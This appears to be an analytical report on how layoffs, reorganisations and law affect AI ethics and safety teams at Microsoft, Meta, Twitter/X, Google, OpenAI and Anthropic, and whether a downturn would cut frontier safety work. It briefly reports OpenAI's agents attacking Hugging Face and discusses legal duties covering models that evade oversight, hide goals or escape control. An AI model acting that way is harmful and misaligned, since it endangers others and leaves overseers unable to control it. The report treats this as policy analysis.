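Twitch laid off about 400 of its 2,500 employees in March 2023, or 16 percent, including its entire responsible-AI team, a "handful" of people. The team was cut at 6.3 times the company-wide rate. A former member told the Washington Post that other employees who had worked on responsible AI alongside their main jobs moved to different topics. Twitch made all teams building AI products responsible for bias, according to a Financial Times report that Creatori di Futuro republished.

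Twitch also laid off some trust-and-safety staff. It had recently bought more outside capacity for handling users' reports, and a former employee told Duffy that this probably made managers comfortable with the cut. So the number of people reviewing reports may hardly have fallen. The same employee thought outsourced teams were less useful for working out the platform's rules in advance.

The Financial Times listed Google among the companies that had cut responsible-AI jobs but gave no number. A Google spokesperson told Bove that the claims were inaccurate and that the company was still investing in these teams. Google's website still listed a team called "Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology". The evidence of cuts is better for Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds content-moderation tools, which reportedly lost at least a third of its staff early in 2023 (PYMNTS). Google's parent Alphabet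 had announced 12,000 layoffs that January, about 6 percent of its workforce, so the percentage cut at Jigsaw was at least 5.5 times the company-wide one.

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, had no dedicated ethics team, so there is no percentage cut to report. Its summer 2022 layoffs included one of the only employees working full time on fairness in machine learning, and a new internal working group on the subject lost momentum as a result, a former employee told the Washington Post.

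### How the denominator changes the result

| Unit | What happened to it | Unit's loss | Company's loss | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation (September 2022) | Mostly dispersed | The whole team, but under half its people | 13% | 7.7 for the team, below 4 for the people |
| Meta, Responsible AI (November 2023) | Dispersed | No reported dismissals | 21,000 jobs over 2022 and 2023 | 0 |
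| Twitter, machine-learning ethics (November 2022) | Dismissed | 94% | About 50% | 1.9 |
| Twitter, trust and safety (4 November 2022) | Partly dismissed | About 15% | About 50% | 0.3 |
| X, all trust and safety (from October 2022) | Reduced | A third | 75% | 0.4 |
| X, safety engineers (from October 2022) | Reduced | 80% | 75% | 1.1 |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (March 2023) | Dismissed, after most had transferred | 100% of the last seven or so | About 4.5% | 22 |
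| Twitch, responsible AI (March 2023) | Dismissed | 100% | 16% | 6.3 |
| Google, Jigsaw (early 2023) | Reduced | At least a third | About 6% | At least 5.5 |

Microsoft has the largest relative cut in the table, though it dismissed fewer ethics staff than Twitter did. When a company abolishes a whole team, the relative cut is 100 divided by the percentage of all employees laid off, so it depends only on the company's overall layoff rate. Microsoft had a little over 220,000 employees and laid off 4.5 percent of them, which gives 22. If it had laid off half of them, the figure would have been 2 for the same seven people.

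The ratio has the opposite defect at a company that cuts most of its staff. After X lost three-quarters of its workforce, no team's ratio could exceed 1.3. Retention rates help in such cases. X kept about 67 percent of its trust-and-safety staff but only 20 percent of its safety engineers, compared with 25 percent of its workforce overall.

The choice of denominator for safety staff matters just as much. Suppose Microsoft dismissed seven people in March 2023. That would be 23 percent of the team's 30 members in 2020, a relative cut of 5. But Microsoft said "hundreds" of people worked on responsible AI. Even if that meant only 200, seven people would be 3.5 percent, a relative cut of 0.8, which is slightly smaller than the cut across the company. The relative cut is therefore 22, 5 or 0.8, depending on the denominator. The last figure relies on a total that Microsoft never broke down, and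 some of those people may have worked on responsible AI for only part of their week. But 22 is no better a measure of Microsoft's cut to responsible AI, because it leaves out everyone outside the team.

Very small teams also cannot take an average cut. For a team of seven, a 4.5 percent cut is about a third of one person. The team's relative cut is therefore zero if it loses nobody and above 3 if it loses one member.

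The same problem would arise at a frontier developer. If Anthropic cut 5 percent of its staff and closed a ten-person evaluation group, the relative cut would be 20 for that group but 1.7 for the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counts at Anthropic, and lower still if that count is too small. To judge the cut, a reader would need the size of the whole safety function before and after.

Contractors complicate both the numerator and the denominator. The 50 percent figure that Roth gave for Twitter as a whole does not seem to include contractors, though they did much of its moderation. Meta's 200 moderators were also on contracts. Its main moderation subcontractor in Africa was cutting jobs too, according to PYMNTS, and those workers would appear only in the subcontractor's own figures. Counting only employees would miss most of the people who review harmful posts, but including contractors can make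 a company look careful simply because it outsources a lot.

The ethics cuts were small in absolute numbers. Twitter dismissed 17 people, Microsoft fewer than 10, Twitch a handful and Snap one, or about thirty in total, excluding Google's disputed number and whoever left Meta. According to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, the Financial Times also put the affected staff in the dozens, a small fraction of the tens of thousands whom the big companies laid off. The share of such specialists who lost their jobs is unclear, because nobody seems to have counted how many there were.

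### Surviving teams and the selection problem

Newspapers report the closing of an ethics team but rarely report that one survived layoffs intact, which distorts any average taken from press reports.

Suppose ten companies each have an ethics team of ten people, and each lays off 10 percent of its staff. One company abolishes its ethics team and the other nine leave theirs alone. Together the ethics teams lose 10 of their 100 people, the same share as the companies overall, so the true relative cut is 1. But the press reports only the abolished team, whose relative cut is 10. A researcher who collected the press reports could conclude that companies cut ethics staff at ten times the overall rate.

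The sample above has this bias because the reporters started from closures and looked for more of them. It includes surviving teams mostly where a company cited them in reply to an accusation, as Microsoft did with its office and newer teams and Google did with its remaining group. OpenAI also told the Washington Post in March 2023 that it was expanding its policy research, alignment and trust-and-safety teams, though it later dissolved some of its safety teams.

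Other errors understate the cuts. Small cuts escape notice when nobody who lost a job talks to a reporter, and Snap's came out only because a former employee did. Twitter stopped answering press questions after the takeover. Companies also had good reason to describe cuts as reorganisations. The press therefore probably missed many small cuts, but is unlikely to have missed the abolition of a well-known team. On balance, press reports probably overstate the typical relative cut to ethics teams. This is less clear for trust and safety teams, where the largest case rests on figures the company gave to a regulator.

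### Dispersal and the loss of authority

Companies dispersed their teams at least as often as they dismissed them. Meta did so twice, and Microsoft dispersed most of its team in October 2022. Each time, the company said the work would continue inside the product groups, and that argument has some merit. Chowdhury, who had just lost her own team at Twitter, thought closer integration with product development could have advantages if companies were serious about it. An ethicist who sits with the engineers is more likely than an adviser elsewhere in the company to hear about a feature before it is finished.

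The drawback is that the ethicist now answers to the manager who has to ship the product. None of the companies published what its dispersed staff went on to do, so there is no way to tell how many still worked on ethics a year later. A frontier developer that moved its evaluators into the groups that train its models could truthfully say it had dismissed nobody. Anthropic already describes its safety work as spread across the company, so outsiders would find such a move especially hard to notice there.

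Microsoft seems to have been rejecting its ethics team's advice before it cut the team's staff. In a 2022 memo, the team warned that Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool, could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly. It proposed blocking prompts that contained living artists' names and creating a marketplace to sell their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea and launched the tool in several test countries anyway. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. One rejected proposal doesn't prove that the team had no influence, since healthy companies also reject advice. Microsoft nominally kept an ethics team for five months after October, but the remaining members found their plans hard to carry out with so few people.

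Detecting a loss of this kind would require a record of what the team recommended and what the company then did, because staffing figures would not show it. In this case, that record exists only because employees gave the memo's contents to a journalist.

### Which functions went first

Central teams that advised other teams were cut first. Meta closed one before its mass layoffs, Microsoft shrank its team to seven people months before announcing its own layoffs, and Twitter removed its ethics researchers at the start of Musk's cuts. Jobs of this kind did not come back quickly. The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025) describes Lisa Talia Moretti, a British specialist who had advised companies on adopting AI. In October 2024 she found that jobs in her field had fallen sharply. Hers is only one case, but companies were spending heavily on AI at the time.

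Staff who handled reports every day were more likely to keep their jobs. Twitter cut its front-line moderators least on the first day, and much of its wider trust-and-safety staff remained when X answered the Australian regulator. Meta continued to report tens of thousands of safety workers. Microsoft kept its rule-writing office, and companies kept the people they had already placed in product groups.

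Companies seem to have cut the people who built safety tools more deeply than the people who used them. X lost four-fifths of its safety engineers, compared with a third of its safety staff overall, Jigsaw lost at least a third of its people, and Meta abandoned a finished fact-checking tool. These are only three examples, and Jigsaw did policy research as well as software. A platform can keep reviewing posts for some time with its existing tools, so the effect of losing the engineers would appear slowly.

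## Whether shortage of money caused the cuts

Using the cuts of 2022–2024 to predict what an AI downturn would do takes an argument with several steps:

1. Technology companies were short of money between 2022 and 2024.
2. They cut their responsible-AI and trust-and-safety teams because of that shortage.
3. A shortage would put the same pressure on frontier safety work.
4. A downturn would leave AI developers short of money.
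5. So in a downturn, developers would cut frontier safety work.

Whether a downturn would leave a developer short of money depends on the company, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet entered the sell-off in different financial positions. The law and customers would largely determine whether frontier safety work came under the same pressure. The two claims about 2022–2024 are easier to check, and both are weaker than they appear.

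Twitter and Snap were literally short of money, but the larger companies were not. Microsoft and Alphabet were very profitable throughout, and Meta made more than $20 billion in profit in 2022 even though its revenue dipped slightly. All of these companies faced slower growth and investors who wanted lower costs, and a company can face that pressure even when it has plenty of cash. A more accurate premise is that technology companies were under pressure to cut costs. The projection then applies more widely, because Anthropic's large reserves would not protect its safety teams from shareholders who wanted a smaller loss.

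### Other reasons for the cuts

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in November 2022 that he had invested in the expectation that the pandemic's surge in online activity would last, and that he had been wrong. Sundar Pichai of Google gave a similar explanation two months later. Over-hiring explains well the size of the layoffs and why so many companies announced them at once, but not why they cut ethics teams. The teams at Meta and Microsoft were older than most of that hiring.

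AI developers may have over-hired too, but mainly in sales, so a company that was only correcting for this would presumably lay off salespeople before safety researchers.

The new owner's convictions, rather than a shortage of money, might explain the cuts at Twitter. Elon Musk had criticised the platform's moderation before he bought it, but he said the company was losing more than $4 million a day and that he had no choice about the layoffs. The shortage was real, though Musk had made it worse by borrowing heavily against the company to buy it. If his views on moderation had driven the first round, trust-and-safety staff should have been hit hardest, yet they lost a far smaller share of their jobs than the company as a whole. The later, deeper cuts fit his convictions better, but by then advertisers were leaving and money was scarcer. The two causes can't be separated at Twitter, so it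 is a poor guide to a developer whose owners have not changed.

Political hostility to moderation explains the trust-and-safety cuts better than the ethics cuts. Republican politicians had long accused platforms of censoring conservatives, and the House of Representatives began investigating after the party took control of it in January 2023. None of the companies gave this as a reason, though they would have been unlikely to admit it. The clearest case came in January 2025, when Meta ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States. Zuckerberg linked the decision to free expression and the recent election, and Meta was highly profitable at the time, so politics can end safety work even at a company that is not short of money. Politics is an unlikely reason for closing the ethics teams at Microsoft and Twitch, because those teams did not moderate posts.

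There is better evidence that the cuts came from moving staff and money to generative AI. On the recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery told Microsoft's ethics staff after the October 2022 reorganisation that senior leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. In January 2023 Microsoft announced layoffs and, within a week, a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, so it had money but was choosing to spend it elsewhere. Meta's closure of its Responsible AI team in November 2023 also fits, because most of its members went to the generative-AI group while Meta's revenue was growing by more than 20 percent a year. But Meta had broken up its Responsible Innovation team, and Twitter had dismissed its ethics researchers, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

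The companies mostly said they were moving the work into product teams. Many people did move, so this was more than an excuse, but it doesn't explain why the companies moved them when they did. Technology companies also reorganise often. One intern interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) had three bosses in three months. At that rate, companies would probably have closed some ethics teams in 2022 and 2023 even without layoffs.

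Cost pressure therefore explains the size of the layoffs, much of what happened at Twitter, and probably the last dismissals from Microsoft's ethics team. It does not explain Meta's closure of November 2023, and at Microsoft in October 2022 the hurry to release products seems at least as important. These judgments rely on timing and on what managers chose to say, because the companies have not published the budget decisions behind the cuts.

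### Why these teams had little protection

Cost pressure also does not explain why managers chose to cut these teams in particular. Two interview studies suggest that the teams were in a weak position well before their companies needed to save money.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Its co-authors include Rumman Chowdhury, who later led the ethics team that Twitter cut. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. They most often described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, mainly from bad press and sometimes from the law. Some practitioners won investment by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases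 the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model headed for release.

A budget justified by managers' fear of exposure can shrink when journalists lose interest, even in a good year. A team that prevents scandals also removes the best argument for its own funding. Most interviewees said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work, and most had at least some difficulty explaining that effect to others. Volunteers struggled to describe their work in terms that counted at performance reviews.

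Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. Interviewees generally found colleagues friendly and willing to help, but product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of someone's launch. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive.

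Ethics workers responded by making their case in the company's terms. Some avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help make a better product. The intern with three bosses worked at a company that made its money from users' attention. His job was to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more than restricting it, and he saw no evidence that strong while he was there. Frequent reorganisations made it harder for workers to make their case, because they depended on personal relationships with product teams and had to rebuild them each time.

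Both samples are small and non-random. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Nearly everyone in the two studies worked on responsible AI, so the evidence mostly shows how the people asking for money saw budgets. Ali and colleagues did interview one director from outside the field, who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. Neither study tracked which teams survived a round of layoffs, so the findings can explain why ethics teams were vulnerable to cuts but can't show that this vulnerability caused them.

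Alignment researchers have some of the same weaknesses. They can rarely show what harm their work prevented, and they rely on managers to allocate them chips. Evaluators are better placed because their tests produce a score, and a safety framework links that score to a decision the company has promised to make. This gives evaluators a kind of authority that the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study wanted and mostly lacked, though it lasts only as long as the company keeps its promise.

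### Teams that closed while money was plentiful

At OpenAI, at least, frontier safety teams were not secure from 2024 to the autumn of 2026, even though revenue and investment were growing quickly. A shortage of money is therefore not the only reason companies close safety teams.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" despite the promise of 20 percent. He was describing a shortage of chips, which the boom may well have made worse, because serving customers and training new models required the same chips. He also described a long disagreement with the leadership over priorities, which money would not have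 resolved.

The closure came six months after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, were "being increasingly marginalized". He thought the matter was settled when three safety-minded directors lost their board seats after Altman's return. So a struggle over who ran the company probably contributed more to the team's closure than its budget did.

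Two smaller teams followed. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for such systems, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Brundage wrote at the time that its members would join other teams and that some projects would pass to a new group called Mission Alignment. OpenAI disbanded that group in February 2026 after 16 months and told TechCrunch that its members had moved to other roles (Ropek 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). It made the group's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", but he had left the company by August.

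Mission Alignment and Superalignment did different work, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. Data Phoenix describes Mission Alignment as a group of six or seven people that helped explain OpenAI's mission to staff and the public and checked that the company's operations were consistent with it. On that description, closing the group ended little or no technical safety research, but it removed people whose job was to hold the company to its mission.

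The most disputed case concerns the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin (2026) updated an earlier article with the denial in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

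Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its original story and concluded that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. This is hard to reconcile with Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. The two sides seem to agree that senior staff now lead the work by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of the work. Jain presumably has one, but as head of safety she has much else to oversee.

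Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had also put the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research leader whose title became vice president of research and safety. Chen said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics, as summarised by The Next Web, said a safety team that reports to research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Ali and colleagues' findings partly support Chen, since their interviewees had better experiences when product teams consulted them early. But the interviewees also wanted the authority to require changes before a launch, and moving a team into research does not give it that authority.

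OpenAI was not short of money at the time. Its annualised revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and it had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of shares, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Engadget reports that OpenAI described the Preparedness restructuring as part of "streamlining" before its share listing, after Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. That is pressure from future shareholders, which is more like what Microsoft and Meta faced in 2022 than like a cash shortage.

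At Meta, people did leave. In June 2026 it hired three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that made security tools for companies using AI. *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (Axios, 2026) linked the hiring to concern about the safety of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Four months later Meta let them go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed clashing work styles and said its AI division was still focused on safety, alignment and severe risks. Meta did not say who would take over the group's work. The story appeared on 2 October, four days before the Nasdaq composite reached its record, so the sell-off can't have caused the departures.

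Meta had also cut AI staff earlier in the boom, removing about 600 jobs from the same division in October 2025. Those cuts were not specific to safety. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, wrote that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). A newly formed group that included many of Meta's expensive recent hires lost nobody. Managers who want speed will cut staff in good years too, and teams whose job includes slowing launches are at particular risk.

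Anthropic has not closed a comparable team, but it weakened a commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had pledged that the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so testing and reporting continue, but the consequence of a bad result has changed. The company was not short of money, as its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, and the new condition concerns competition rather than cost.

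### Dismissals over confidential information

OpenAI has also fired safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information, and these dismissals should not be counted as cuts. In April 2024 it reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, although Silicon UK could not establish what information was involved.

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers dispute this. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that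 the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it did not describe the breach in detail.

Whoever is right, firing someone for a breach of trust differs from cutting a job to save money, because the company can still hire a replacement. Such dismissals could still weaken safety work. The three researchers feared that theirs would discourage colleagues from speaking openly, and staff who worry about contact with METR may tell outside evaluators less. This could happen in any year and would not show up in a budget.

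### What a downturn would add

OpenAI closed three teams in 21 months of rapid growth, or four in about 26 months if the Financial Times is right about Preparedness. This suggests that a downturn would cause fewer closures than newspapers would attribute to it. Suppose that a team of this kind has a 40 percent chance of closing in an ordinary year and a 60 percent chance in a downturn year. Of ten such teams, about six would close in the downturn year, but about four would have closed anyway. These percentages are invented, and the true ones are unknown, but any estimate of a downturn's effect has to subtract the closures expected in an ordinary year.

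That rate may be much lower elsewhere. Almost all of the closures happened at OpenAI, which has had unusual conflicts over safety and gets unusually close press attention. Closing a team also doesn't necessarily reduce the work. OpenAI says it moved the work each time, and a fast-growing company can add safety staff even as it closes safety teams. The boom cases are therefore good evidence that safety teams can lose independence and authority when money is plentiful, but poor evidence about how much testing and research a company does.

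The 2022–2024 record suggests that money matters more for whether staff keep their jobs than for whether their team closes. Microsoft and Meta moved most of their ethics staff into other groups, but the people still on Microsoft's team when the company-wide layoffs came lost their jobs. OpenAI reassigned the members of its closed teams during the boom, when it had plenty of vacancies. Meta's parting with the Virtue AI staff is an exception, and the pattern comes from only a handful of cases. But if the pattern holds, reorganisations like those OpenAI has carried out since 2024 would start to lead to job losses once the company stopped hiring.

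A downturn might also remove some of the causes of team closures. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended when their leaders resigned, and researchers are less likely to resign when other companies aren't hiring. Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems until 2024, later joined a new AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and fewer such companies would find funding in a downturn. If competition led Anthropic to drop its unconditional pause pledge, a slowdown affecting every developer might reduce the pressure to keep up. A downturn that hurt only one developer would probably increase that pressure, because the company would be falling behind its rivals while short of money. OpenAI was closest to that position in December 2026.

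## Which safety work the law requires, and whether a downturn would change the law

OpenAI could close or rearrange its safety teams because no law required it to keep them. The main laws on frontier AI, from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents, but none requires a safety team of any particular size. In a downturn, a mandate protects only the safety work that it legally requires developers to carry out, document or submit to.

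### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks it creates. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of revenue, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

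Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework, gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The signatory also has outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

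The Code is the only one of these texts that deals with resources. Signatories promise that their management bodies will ensure that the people responsible for managing severe risks get staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to the level of risk. Evaluation teams should also get enough chips, engineering help and time. The Code doesn't put a number on "appropriate", so a company in a downturn could argue that fewer people are now enough. But it would have to make that argument to a regulator that can fine it, which no American state law would require.

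### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and was the model for the laws in New York and Illinois. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 34 times that amount, so a bad year would not free a big developer from these duties. A young company with little revenue only has to publish a basic report on each new model, report accidents and follow the law's whistleblower rules.

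A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which can be in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. A company that carried out fewer assessments would have less to send. Large developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

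The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

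New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed an early version in December 2025 and a renegotiated final version, closer to California's law, in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's law and covers nearly the same list of topics, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must register with a new state office called DIGIT and renew every two years or when the model changes owner. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day.

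If a struggling developer sold itself, the registration rule would require the buyer to file again. Large developers share the cost of running DIGIT, so a fall in the state's tax revenue would not necessarily weaken the office. DIGIT may add reporting requirements without a new statute.

During the sell-off, New York has been preparing to enforce the law. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has also set up an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026)). In September Hochul said she was considering further rules, including one requiring kill switches that could shut down an out-of-control model (Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en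 72 horas* (2026)).

Illinois went further than California and New York when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require developers to retain an independent auditor each year. The act defines a framework in the same words as California's law, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (*Public Act 104-0538*). Its deadlines for reporting incidents match New York's (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026), as do its maximum fines (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

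Under the Illinois law, developers must file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, so a company that faithfully followed a thin framework could presumably pass.

| Law | Staff or money | Tests | Documents | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
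|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Signatories to the Code promise appropriate resources | Required | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | None | Those the company's own framework promises | Framework, model reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries | None required; the company describes its approach | $1 million per violation |
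| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | None, beyond a share of the regulator's costs | As in California | As in California, plus registration | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027 and 2028) | None, beyond fees | As in California | As in California, plus disclosure statements | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What a company can change on its own

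Under the state laws, a company writes the framework it must follow and can later change it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

If a company's framework promises four rounds of biological-weapons tests for each new model, running only two to save money would break the law. But the company could lawfully run two if it first changed the promise to two and explained why, provided the framework still covered every required topic. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development, and the statute did not require the company to keep the pledge.

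The company would still have to disclose the cut. The state laws forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the company could not keep claiming four rounds. The ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith, and companies may redact trade secrets and security details, so readers might still struggle to see how much had changed.

California's law gives some safety staff limited protection against dismissal. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. An employee who sues must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A company that included a recent whistleblower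 in a round of layoffs would therefore need good records of how it chose whom to dismiss. Colleagues who had reported nothing would not have this protection, and the company could close their whole team. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists similar protections in Illinois, but New York's Act has none.

### Which functions are compulsory

The law gives the strongest support to the staff who write and file frameworks, model reports and incident reports. These documents have deadlines, and a regulator can easily see when one is missing, so even a company in deep financial trouble would have to keep someone to produce them.

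The EU requires developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. The state laws effectively do too, because a developer's framework must explain how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level, but they don't set the number or difficulty of the tests. For safeguards and monitoring, a developer must describe how it reduces catastrophic risks and then do what it described, but the law largely leaves the strength of its filters to the company. Developers must also secure model weights under similar terms, though the state laws single out the weights of unreleased models.

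None of these laws requires long-term alignment research, though they do cover some of the work that alignment researchers do. The framework a company writes under state law must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, and the EU Code requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. Checking whether the company's next model hides its goals is therefore work that the law requires, at least indirectly. But a company could end research on aligning systems much more capable than today's without rewriting its framework or telling a regulator.

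### Duties in company charters

Anthropic's and OpenAI's charters add duties beyond those in legislation. At Anthropic, managers could cut a safety team without a shareholder vote. The board could overrule them, and if it did not, Anthropic's trust could replace most of the directors. The trustees have no stake in the company, so a falling share price would give them no personal reason to favour cuts. But they choose directors and do not set budgets, so they would probably act only after a cut large enough for them to notice.

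Outside shareholders could not vote through a cut. Anthropic also gave its seven founders a special share, held through a company they control, with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Other employees receive shares that can vote on only a few matters. Shareholders can still press for savings by selling their shares, and the founders might want savings themselves.

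Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic for failing to balance its public purpose with other interests. In a listed company, they need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. People whom a badly tested model might harm have no such right. The law also protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

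OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, to accept its plan to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation. They accepted it in October 2025, after OpenAI made a series of commitments to them. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require extra safeguards and stop the release of a model.

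On paper this is a stronger protection than Anthropic's duty to balance interests. Its value in a downturn depends on whether closing an evaluation team counts as a question of safety or as ordinary staffing. If it is safety, the directors would not be allowed to consider the savings. OpenAI would have good reason to call it staffing, and it has described past closures as reorganisations. The committee could still refuse to release a model that had not been properly tested, which would make testing hard to abandon. Its power over research that is not tied to a release is less clear.

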